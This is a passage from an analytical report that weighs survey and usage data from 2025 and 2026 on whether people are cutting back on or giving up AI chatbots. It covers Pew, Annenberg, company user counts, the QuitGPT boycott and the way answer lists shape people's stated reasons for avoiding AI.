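Future's 2026 respondents were very probably less likely to report heavy use than its 2025 respondents, by about six percentage points. Some of this drop plausibly reflects a real change in habits, especially among people who had only just started using AI in 2025. But a modest change in the sample, the wording or the quality checks, or a combination of these, could account for much of it. The rise in non-users is less convincing evidence of a change among the public, because its statistical support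 is weaker and larger surveys show use growing.

The most useful missing detail is the split between readers and non-readers in 2025. With it, Future could compare heavy use in 2025 and 2026 within each group. If heavy use fell by around 30% in both, a change in the number of readers could not be the cause. The same comparison within each country and age group would account for most of the other differences in who answered.

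Future would also need to publish the exact question from both years, because reweighting can't correct for a switch from "generative AI" to "chatbots". If it also named the panel supplier and reported how many interviews the supplier discarded in each wave, readers could see whether the quality checks had changed. Anyone could redo the significance test without guessing if Future published the size of the 2025 sample and the weighted margins of error. And if Future surveyed the same people in both years, it could count how many of the heavy users of 2025 had cut down or stopped.

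## Chatbot use in larger surveys and in usage records

The number of people using chatbots kept growing in 2026, and surveys with better samples than Future's and the companies' own user counts mostly show no sign that people were giving them up. There is less evidence about how often people used them, and one writer makes a reasonable case that American use had levelled off by the middle of the year.

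### Pew's surveys of American adults

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from its probability panel between 17 and 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. It found that 49% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in August 2024.

In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 "Do you ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second. Answers to the old question therefore couldn't show whether anyone had quit, and the 49% from the new question leaves out most people who had. That 49% is still about one and a half times the share who had ever tried a chatbot eighteen months earlier. This part of the change in wording probably makes the growth look smaller than it was.

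Another part may have had the opposite effect and exaggerated the 16-point rise. In 2024 Pew counted the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users without asking whether they used one. Some of these people may have used a chatbot inside another app without knowing the word for it. But 57% of them would have had to be users to account for the whole rise, which is hard to believe of people who had heard nothing about chatbots.

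Pew has also asked about ChatGPT alone since 2023:

| Survey | Share of American adults | Question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% | Have ever used ChatGPT |
| February–March 2024 | 23% | Have ever used ChatGPT |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | Have ever used ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | 44% | Ever use ChatGPT |

The 10-point rise in the last year is nearly as large as the 11-point rise the year before, despite the stricter wording. In 2026, ChatGPT use was about twice as common among adults under 50 (57%) as among older adults (28%), according to Pew Research Center.

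These questions measure whether people use chatbots at all, while TechRadar's page headline was about heavy use. In February 2026, about a quarter of American adults used a chatbot daily, including 12% who used one several times a day and 4% who used one "almost constantly". Pew gives no earlier figures for this question, so its data can't show whether heavy use rose or fell.

A broader question does go back several years. Pew has repeatedly asked people for their impression of how often they "interact with" AI of any kind:

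| How often people interact with AI | Dec 2022 | Feb 2024 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day or more | 28% | 22% | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| Less than several times a week | 44% | 50% | 43% | 38% | 34% |

Frequent contact with AI rose by 5 points between the last two columns, which cover part of the period in which heavy chatbot use fell among Future's respondents. If the June 2025 survey was about as large as the 2026 one, *z* for that rise is around 4.6 after allowing for weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

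However, this series partly measures what people think of as AI. Frequent contact fell by 6 points between December 2022 and February 2024, although ChatGPT was brand new at the start of that period and 23% of adults had tried it by the end. Until 2026, Pew defined AI just before asking respondents how often they interacted with it, giving speech and picture recognition as examples. It dropped the definition in 2026, so some people may have had different things in mind. Contact with AI can also include the summaries above search results, which 60% of adults say they read.

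### Future's respondents next to Pew's

Future and Pew asked similar enough questions in 2026 for a rough comparison of levels.

| Use of chatbots | Pew, February 2026 | Future, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day or more | 16% | 14% |
| Once a day, or almost daily | 8% | 17% |
| Less often | 25% | 40% |
| Never | 51% | 30% |

The largest difference, 21 points, is in the bottom row. Chance can't produce a gap that large in samples of this size, and the few months between the surveys probably explain little of it. How respondents were recruited probably explains more. Pew Research Center, which interviews some people by telephone, found that about three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. If Future used an opt-in online panel, it would have missed people who are rarely online.

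The answer options could account for some of the rest. Pew first asked whether people used chatbots, then asked only those who said yes how often they did. Future's respondents seem to have had a single list of options, so someone who tried ChatGPT once last year could reasonably pick "less often" instead of "never".

The top row is more useful for judging the fall in heavy use. Future's figure for 2026 is close to Pew's, but the 20% implied for 2025 is higher than the 16% Pew found in February 2026. If heavy use was growing in the United States, as the question about AI in general suggests, Pew's figure for 2025 would have been below 16%, and the gap between it and Future's 20% would be wider. This is consistent with Future having an unusually keen sample in 2025 and a more ordinary one in 2026.

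The comparison has limits. Future probably surveyed British people too, and Pew did not. Pew also offered "almost constantly" as the top answer, which can make "several times a day" seem moderate and easier to choose. The agreement in 2026 is partly luck, because Future found many more chatbot users than Pew, but a smaller proportion of them were heavy users (20%, against about 33% of Pew's).

### What companies count as a user

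Companies can count their users directly, so their figures don't depend on who answers a survey. They usually count active users, roughly meaning accounts or devices that used a service at least once in a given week or month. The choice of period makes a large difference, since somebody who opens ChatGPT only on the first of each month is active in every month of the year but in only about twelve weeks.

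OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly gives weekly figures, while Google gives monthly ones for its Gemini app.

| When | ChatGPT | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | – | 650 million monthly |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | over 750 million monthly |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million weekly | – |
| July 2026 | nearly 1 billion weekly | 950 million monthly |
| August 2026 | – | 1 billion monthly |
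| Early December 2026 | about 1.2 billion weekly | – |

Most of the Gemini figures come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) dates the milestone to August. The February figure for ChatGPT comes from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the July figure from Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026), and the latest from Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

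ChatGPT grew more slowly for a time than OpenAI had hoped. Hess reported that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and ChatGPT was still just short of that seven months later. It added about 100 million weekly users from late February to late July 2026, or about 20 million a month. Future's survey came out during this slower period.

OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November that active users had reached 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). That is five times the monthly rate of growth in the spring. Some of the increase could come from a broader definition of active users. When OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" on 31 July, BNN Bloomberg noted that the total covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. It is unclear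 whether the November total did too.

OpenAI and Google both benefit from impressive totals, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public. An outside estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower gives some support to OpenAI's figures. It put ChatGPT's app at a billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The article's full title says this happened "just as AI sentiment worsens", so people were apparently using the app more while liking the technology less.

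### How a count can rise while people leave

A user count rises when new and returning users outnumber those who stop, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many stop. If 90 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users had left between February and July, the company could still have reported a billion by attracting 190 million others.

The counts are also worldwide, while Future surveyed people in one or two countries. The United States and the United Kingdom together have roughly 320 million adults. If the share who never use chatbots had risen by six points in both countries, as it did in Future's sample, about 19 million more adults would be non-users. ChatGPT added that many users elsewhere in one slow month, so a decline of the size Future found could have happened without visibly changing the global total.

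Other data, which cover only the American market, measure each company's share of it. The analytics firm Apptopia found that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo points out that Comscore gave neither the size of its panel nor a margin of error.

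ChatGPT's share can shrink without its use falling. If Americans sent 40% more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT received as many as before (50% of 140 is 70). If the total grew by less, ChatGPT received fewer. But even then, people may have switched to Gemini rather than given up chatbots. Future's question about frequency covered all chatbots, so switching between them shouldn't have affected its results.

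Many people use more than one chatbot. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults said they used chatbots at all, so users seem to average well over two chatbots each. Adding ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users to Gemini's 1 billion would therefore count many people twice.

### The case for a plateau

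In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, an essay from June 2026, Weinberg argues that AI use has stopped growing but hasn't collapsed. The title answers a New York Times Magazine headline from the year before. According to Weinberg, about a third of Americans actively use AI, a third use it occasionally and a third never do, and these shares hadn't shifted much in the six months to a year before the essay. Weinberg says people had come to feel worse about AI, however.

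Weinberg runs DuckDuckGo, a search company that makes all its AI features optional and offers a chatbot designed for privacy. The essay presents these products as a good fit for a public with mixed feelings about AI. Because this argument suits his business, much as Future's findings suit Future, the data behind it are worth checking.

Gallup's surveys of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, provide the best evidence for a plateau because they repeat the same questions. In the figures Weinberg quotes, the share who never use AI fell from 21% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, and the share who use it only monthly or every few months went from 32% to 31%. That leaves about 47% who used it more often in 2025 and 50% in 2026. Use was close to flat, and the small change was upward, opposite to Future's results. Anger about AI rose from 22% to 31% over the same period. Young people, who took up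 chatbots early, may also have less room to increase their use than their parents do.

The second source is Microsoft, which estimates use from anonymised records of activity on its products. It counts a person as an AI user if they spend at least 90 minutes a month (about three minutes a day) on services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Just over 30% of working-age Americans passed this threshold, according to the company's figures in Weinberg's essay. That supports the essay's point that most people aren't regular users. But the share had risen 3 percentage points since the end of 2025, an increase of about a tenth within six months, so use was still growing.

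The third source is Datos, which tracks the websites that people visit on desktop computers. In June 2025, 21% of devices were used to visit AI tools at least ten times, 17% one to nine times, and 62% not at all. A single month can't show a trend. The figures probably also understate use, since a person may use chatbots only on a phone, or on a work computer but not a home one. In the United States, 75% of monthly AI sessions take place in mobile apps, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*, and Datos's desktop figures would not include them.

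Weinberg also cites a Searchlight Institute survey in which 58% of Americans reported "using or trying" AI. About half of those people used it at least a few times a month, and the rest once a month or less. The figure is higher than Pew's 49%, as expected from a question that includes people who only tried AI.

The essay is persuasive about the size of each group. Future's own 2026 respondents split almost exactly into the thirds it describes, if daily or near-daily use counts as active. Pew's respondents don't fit as well, because half of American adults don't use chatbots, but Pew also found that only about a third of adults (34%) used one at least several times a week.

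The essay's evidence on the trend is weaker. Of the figures it gives, only Gallup's show little change over a full year, and they cover one generation. Among all American adults, ChatGPT use rose by 10 points in Pew's surveys in the year to February 2026. Most of that rise could have come early in the year, with growth flattening later, but the increase in Microsoft's figures came after the end of 2025.

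Pew's results suggest that growth in the United States could slow soon. Among people who don't use chatbots, 67% thought they were unlikely to start in the next twelve months, and 20% thought it at least somewhat likely. If everyone in that 20% started and nobody stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise only from 49% to about 59%. The share could still go higher, because people are poor at predicting what they will do with a new technology.

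### Reach, frequency and time

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three measures as one, though each can change without the others. Reach is the share of people who use chatbots at all, frequency is how often those people use them, and time is how long they spend on them.

A weekly user count counts somebody who opens ChatGPT thirty times a week the same as somebody who has cut back to once. Weinberg compares this to eating meat. About 95% of Americans eat meat, but in another survey 70% said they were cutting down on red meat.

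New users can also lower heavy users' share of all users, because many of them use chatbots only occasionally at first. If 40 of 100 adults use chatbots and 16 of those 40 do so several times a day, heavy users make up 40% of users. If ten more adults become occasional users over the next year and nobody else changes, that share falls to 32%, though there are still 16 heavy users. An article about users' habits, rather than those of all adults, could report this as a decline.

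However, this can't explain Future's result, because its figures of 20% and 14% are shares of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots. In the example, that share stays at 16%.

People can also use chatbots less often because they get more done in each visit. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that people were giving Gemini "complex, multi-step agentic queries", as Rijo reported, meaning jobs that the software carries out over many steps from one instruction. A person who used to ask ten questions while planning a trip might now make one request, and would truthfully report using a chatbot less often.

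Other evidence contradicts only one of Future's two main changes, the rise in non-users. That rise implies that the share of respondents who were users fell from about 76% to 70%. Pew found the share of users growing among American adults, Gallup found it steady or slightly up among the young, and Microsoft found more people passing its 90-minute threshold. Pew did its fieldwork in February, and Future may have surveyed people several months later. They could both be right about the American public, but only if the trend reversed in the spring of 2026, when Microsoft was reporting growth.

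The fall in heavy use is harder to reject. Pew's series shows contact with AI rising, but it covers much more than chatbots. Gallup's figures for more frequent use among young people rose slightly, but they combine people who use AI once a week with those who use it all day. OpenAI's paid subscriptions, which may be a better sign of commitment, rose from over 50 million in February to over 100 million in December, but Faisal notes that only the December total includes business plans.

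Daily user counts would help most, especially separate counts for the United States and the United Kingdom. If daily users fell while weekly users rose, heavy use could have declined, as Future's respondents reported. Google's latest results give no daily figure for Gemini, according to Rijo, and the totals OpenAI announced in 2026 counted weekly users or "active users" in general.

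## People who limit or give up AI on purpose

The number of chatbot users can grow even while some people leave, so overall figures don't show whether anyone fits TechRadar's headline. To fit it, a person must have used AI, then deliberately cut back or stopped because they preferred dealing with humans. News stories about a backlash against AI often mix up four groups, and a survey needs a different question to identify each one.

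| What the person did | A question that would catch it |
|---|---|
| Never started | Have you ever used a chatbot? |
| Limits AI | Do you deliberately use AI less than you could? |
| Stopped using one product | Which chatbots have you dropped in the past year, and which do you use now? |
| Stopped altogether | Have you ever used a chatbot and, if so, do you still use one? |

The figures for non-users in Nield's article (30%) and the Pew Research Center survey (51%) don't distinguish people who never used AI from those who stopped using it.

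Opinion questions are even less useful for counting people who limit or give up AI. RAi UK cites a poll by the communications firm Edelman in which 46% of British respondents said they reject AI, but a person can reject AI in principle and still use it at work every day.

### Deliberate limits in the United Kingdom

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, with a margin of error of at least 2 points. Some of these people are positive about AI. The figure comes from the Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults, which the university's Digital Futures Institute ran with RAi UK from 12 to 15 June. King's published it on 10 July 2026, the day before Nield's article.

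The most common reason for limiting AI use was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for current ways of working (22%). The university's announcement and RAi UK's summary don't give the other reasons. If a preference for dealing with people was among them, no more than 22% chose it, compared with 31% in the Future survey. It may not have been an option, since "compliance" and "work" suggest that the researchers wrote the answers with offices in mind.

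It is also unclear whether the 29% who chose privacy are a share of all adults or only of those who limit AI. If they are a share of all adults, and only people who limit AI gave reasons, then about 69% of those people chose privacy. If they are a share of people who limit AI, then about 12% of all adults limit it for privacy reasons.

King's College London says people are "increasingly" choosing to limit or reject AI, but its announcement gives no earlier figure for limiting. It does give earlier figures for worry. The share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If about 2,000 people answered in 2023, *z* for the rise in worry is about 2.5, or 2.2 if weighting adds 30% to the variance. So worry probably did increase, but only slightly over nearly three years.

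*The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper, Roar News, reports that Generation Z are more likely than Millennials and Baby Boomers to use AI regularly, and are also the age group most likely to limit it. Both can be true because people need to have some use for AI before they can hold back from it. A retired person who has never wanted a chatbot may not think of that as limiting AI. But someone who refuses to use AI might well say they limit it, so the 42% could include people who never started.

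In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Anyone can delete ChatGPT, but it is harder to avoid AI in the software a bank or an employer uses. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's and co-author of the study, argues that people therefore need meaningful ways to consent to AI and to opt out where it matters. RAi UK promotes responsible AI, so it has its own reason to draw attention to public unease.

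### Using AI more or less than before

The advertising agency Tinuiti asked 1,037 US adults whether they used AI more or less than a year earlier, in a survey that MarketingProfs dates to November 2025. Some 15% had reduced their use and 45% had increased it, according to BetaNews' *Over a third of US adults now use AI every day*. Among Generation Z and Millennials, 54% used AI more, compared with 38% of older people.

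The 15% is about 156 people. They could include someone who gave up AI altogether, someone who went from ten questions a day to eight, and a student who had just finished a dissertation. The question relies on people remembering how much they used AI a year earlier. Tinuiti also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *2026 AI Trends Study* tells marketers that AI is "no longer emerging" but "embedded", and offers them a report on how to respond.

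Asking the same people about their current use at two different times avoids the problem of memory. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did this with a probability panel. It interviewed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives these results:

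| Use of AI in the past month | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 22% | 16% |
| Many times | 16% | 18% |
| A few times | 28% | 25% |
| Once or twice | 17% | 20% |
| Never | 16% | 21% |

This change is very similar to the one in Future's results, where heavy use fell from about 20% to 14% and non-use rose from about 24% to 30%. It is also much better evidence, because a different mix of respondents can explain little of it. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, allowing for weighting, *z* is about 3.1 for the fall in near-daily use and 2.6 for the rise in "never". The true values are probably higher, because most respondents took part in both rounds and their answers were strongly correlated.

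Summer holidays might explain part of the fall, because students and office workers need AI less in July. But near-daily use also fell among people aged 65 and over, from 17% to 11%, and 73% of them had said in the spring that they weren't working. The largest fall was among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, which fits the British finding that young people are the most likely to limit AI.

Still, people who went a month without AI haven't necessarily given it up, and Annenberg didn't ask why their use had changed. Its question covers using or "interacting with" AI of any kind, so some people may have changed their minds about what counts. People also didn't become more pessimistic about AI as use fell. The share who expected it to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change that chance could easily produce.

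Another American survey found the opposite trend over part of the same period. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports Edison Research's finding that the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT in the past week rose from 36% in February to 43% in May, while the share for Gemini rose from 25% to 38%. Both surveys could be right if use peaked in late spring. People may also remember using a product better when asked about it by name than when asked about "artificial intelligence". Annenberg's result is a good reason to take the fall in Future's survey more seriously, but another round is needed to show whether it lasted.

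### The QuitGPT campaign

Some people have given up ChatGPT as a protest. QuitGPT, a loose coalition of activists, began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge on the campaign's website saying they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions.

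The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. By 2 March, QuitGPT was claiming that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean just sharing a boycott message (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). It later raised the claim to 2.5 million people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or posted about the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

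A sympathetic newsletter, *Raving Against the Machine*, then wrote that the campaign had mobilised over four million people "to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions". That figure included people who had shared a post, not just people who had quit. TechRadar's headline made the same kind of mistake.

No independent figure for the cancellations exists. Even if all 2.5 million people had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. Four million real cancellations would have been a more serious loss, about 8% of OpenAI's roughly 50 million paid subscriptions in February.

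Many subscribers leave in an ordinary year. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a working paper based on the card payments of 174 million American consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. If 45% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers stayed, it would lose about 27 million a year, or 2.3 million a month, without any boycott. This estimate is rough because it applies American rates to the whole world, but it suggests that four million cancellations would be less than two months' normal losses.

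The QuitGPT campaign continued after the row over the Pentagon. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported for Tom's Guide that by June it was a youth-led movement and that OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public had brought it new attention. Two of Future's websites had therefore covered people quitting ChatGPT before the "refuseniks" headline appeared. But QuitGPT's complaints were about political donations and government contracts, and had little to do with wanting human company.

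### Moving to a rival or leaving AI

QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT and move to other chatbots, not to stop using AI, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, made the same appeal, arguing that switching takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are at least as good.

Many people did try Claude. It became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, the day after Anthropic lost its contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But it had already climbed about 100 places on Apple's chart between 28 January, when it was 124th, and 22 February, judging by the figures in Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Going from around 20th to first takes far more downloads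 than going from 124th to 100th, so the dispute probably still helped a lot.

Card payments also show Claude gaining customers, which EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes to new products and viral marketing as well as the clash with the Pentagon. It reported that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, based on data from the research firm Indagari on about 28 million American consumers. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), also using Indagari data, put the growth since January at 75%. If the two figures are comparable, some of the new subscribers had already left.

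None of these figures shows how many of Claude's new customers came from ChatGPT, but the working paper that Lisa describes found that consumers were much less loyal to any one provider than to AI itself. Switching also spiked when companies released major new models, so many people who switched were probably looking for a better product.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked directly about the difference between changing chatbots and giving up AI. It asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price went up by 25%:

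| Response to a 25% price rise | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% | 30 |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% | 15 |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% | 14 |
| Stop using AI tools entirely | 14.5% | 10 |

Of the 24 people who would leave ChatGPT, ten said they would also give up AI. That is more than one might expect, but the sample is tiny and the question was a hypothetical one about money. People often threaten to leave over a price and then stay. The respondents were also unusually keen on chatbots, since 39% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had an individual paid plan. Only 2.9% of American consumers pay for any major AI service, so most people have no subscription to cancel in a boycott.

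In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for people to give up generative AI entirely in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that the leading companies are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. People who joined such a boycott would stop using generative AI altogether, but there is no count of how many have joined one.

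### Familiarity, approval and selective use

Jack Stilgoe, Devlin's co-author and a professor at University College London, says their survey contradicts technology companies' common assumption that the people most familiar with a product will like it most. Even the people who use AI most are ambivalent about it, he says. Generation Z, the main example, uses AI more than older people but still sees more risks than benefits.

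Annenberg's survey supports only part of this. In June and July, Americans who used AI heavily were ambivalent about its future impact on the country, with 29% expecting it to be positive and 29% negative. But among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, only 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. So in the United States, the people who use AI most do like it most. This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, since those who already like it are more likely to use it.

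The two surveys differ partly because comparing generations can show a different pattern from comparing individuals. Young people can worry about AI more than their parents do and also use it more, even if the people who use it most within each generation are the most positive about it.

In Annenberg's survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centres in their area, almost as many as among non-users (64%). By Annenberg's figures, about 78% of the people who opposed local data centres had used AI in the past month. People can consistently use a chatbot and not want a data centre nearby. The other 22% hadn't used AI in that time, so the pollster Cyrus Beschloss exaggerated when he said that all the people who call themselves anti-data-centre or anti-AI are using it (quoted in TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026).

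Weinberg's comparison with eating meat suggests that the 42% who limit AI may not be rejecting it entirely. People cut down on red meat for reasons such as health, cost or ethics, usually without giving up meat. The two most common reasons in the British survey, privacy and sticking with current ways of working, fit this comparison well. Roar News also reports that people often reject AI because it doesn't work the way they want, rather than as a political act.

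But Weinberg goes too far in treating occasional use as a sign that people are limiting themselves. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month may not need it more often. Pollsters could find out which occasional users are holding back by asking whether they had recently wanted to use AI for something and decided against it.

Selective use also doesn't describe people who would rather not use AI at all but feel they have to. One person in the June survey wrote, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". A survey for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common this reluctance is. The polling firm Opinium questioned the British public, students and employers in April. TechFinitive's *Workers don't like AI* reports that 48% would rather avoid AI. Desmarais, in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports that 43% said they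 would continue to use it and 26% said they would not.

The 48% and the 43% could be entirely different people, since they add up to less than 100%. But even if everyone who said they wouldn't use AI was among the 48%, 22% of respondents would rather avoid it but didn't rule out using it. This assumes that both questions went to the same respondents.

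## Why people say they avoid AI, and how the list of answers shapes the reply

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked the 2,502 people who didn't use chatbots how much each of five things was a reason they didn't. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures in the first three columns below, and Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) provides those in the fourth.

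| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 83% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 14% | 85% |

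Pew shuffled the order of the reasons, so none benefited from always being listed first. But the list didn't include preferring people, so somebody who would rather ask a pharmacist than a chatbot had to count that as "not interested" or leave it out. Lack of interest also explains very little, because it mostly restates that these people don't use chatbots.

### The same question with different lists

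For *AI chatbots* (2026), the Finnish cybersecurity company F-Secure gave 280 non-users in the United States and the United Kingdom a list of nine reasons for avoiding AI in April 2026. Distrust (42.9%) and not seeing the need (42.5%) were nearly tied for first, followed by worries about jobs and society at 25%. Only 11.8% chose stored conversations, the answer closest to privacy. None of the nine reasons concerned human contact, but one American man wrote in a comment that he didn't understand "why people are trying to replace all human interaction with AI". F-Secure sells protection against scams and data theft, so it has an interest in presenting chatbots as a security problem.

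*Consumers Report Varying Reasons For Not Using Generative AI* (Chee-Read, 2025), from the research firm Forrester, looked at online adults around the world who had heard of generative AI but never used it. Their most common answer was that they had had no reason to use it. The second most common was a lack of skills in France and Spain, and a lack of trust in North America, the United Kingdom and Australia. Forrester makes its money by selling such research to companies, so it benefits if they think understanding non-users is worth paying for.

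One large survey did include a preference for people among its answers, and respondents chose it most often. Carolan, Martin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,031 American adults in April 2025 for their report *2025*, written for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Of the 39% who hadn't used AI in the past six months, 80% said they preferred interacting with people over machines. Privacy and security followed at 71%, while 63% saw no need for AI and 53% said they needed to feel accountable to another human. Menlo invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, and predicts that many of these barriers will decline, so the 80% figure is inconvenient for it. However, someone can easily agree that people are nicer to deal with than machines without that being why they don't use AI.

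In official statistics, the share of people who give a particular reason can depend heavily on how many answers each person may choose. EIGE's *Individuals* (2026) lists the five answers in the European Union's survey: no need; not knowing the tools existed; not knowing how to use them; concerns about privacy, security or safety; and "other". Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) counts only the main reason, and 7% cited privacy and security. Spain's statistics office, INE, uses the same five answers, but its shares add up to 207%, so people could evidently give several. In Spain, 43.8% cited privacy. Spaniards may worry more about privacy than other Europeans, but probably not six times as much. The share answering "no need" barely differed, at 64% in the EU and 67.1% in Spain.

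| Survey | Who gave reasons | Answers offered | Preference for people | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, reported by Nield | Everyone or only some of the 1,008 | 11, choose several | Second, 31% | First, 32% |
| Pew Research Center | 2,502 American non-users | 5, rate each one | Not offered | Second, 79% |
| F-Secure | 280 American and British non-users | 9, choose several | Not offered | Seventh, 11.8% |
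| Menlo Ventures, reported by Carolan and colleagues | Americans who hadn't used AI for six months | At least 8 | First, 80% | Second, 71% |
| Inflection AI | 101 Americans who hadn't used a chatbot for a week | 25, choose several | Second, in an answer that also called AI overhyped | Fourth, about half |
| Eurostat | EU residents who hadn't used generative AI for three months | 5, main reason only | Not offered | Fourth, 7% |
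| INE | Spanish residents who hadn't used generative AI for three months | 5, choose several | Not offered | Second, 43.8% |
| Forrester, reported by Chee-Read | Online adults who knew of generative AI but had never used it | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In all three lists that included an answer about human contact, that answer ranked first or second. This suggests that Future's result was not a fluke, and that surveys without such an answer miss a reason many people will agree with. We can't tell from this how many people would have given that reason without seeing it on a list.

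### What a list does to the answers

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a classic experiment on this in 1979. They asked comparable groups of people what they most preferred in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers, and the other answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give the results:

| What people most preferred in a job | Chosen from the card | In their own words |
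|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment (or "stimulating work") | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Something not on the card | 1% | Nearly 60% |

Almost nobody who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. Yet pleasant work, good conditions and job satisfaction, which the card didn't list, were each among the most common answers when there was no card. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using the answers people had volunteered, but even the new list covered only 58% of the answers people gave in their own words.

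It is hard to think of every answer people might give when writing a list for them to choose from. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project in which New Yorkers voted on ideas for a greener city and could add their own. The Mayor's Office started the list with 25 ideas, but residents suggested eight of the ten that scored best. Likewise, a preference for human interaction could have been common among Future's respondents for years before the company offered it as an answer.

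A list of answers can also make a reason look more common than it is. Inflection AI asked its 101 respondents why they hadn't used a chatbot, first in their own words and then with 25 boxes to tick. In their own words, they most often said they had no use for one. Given the boxes, they ticked an average of 6.2 each. Environmental impact came first at 62%, though barely 7% had mentioned it before. About half ticked data and privacy, which almost no one had volunteered.

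Inflection concludes that the environment was a respectable way to express a broader distrust of AI companies. That may be right, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. People usually write only one short reason in an empty box, even if they have several. Respondents had also just given their practical reason, so they may have taken the second question as an invitation to add other objections. On Future's list, environmental concerns came tenth out of eleven, at 11%. The two samples differ, but such a large gap is a reason not to treat a tick as a measure of how much something matters.

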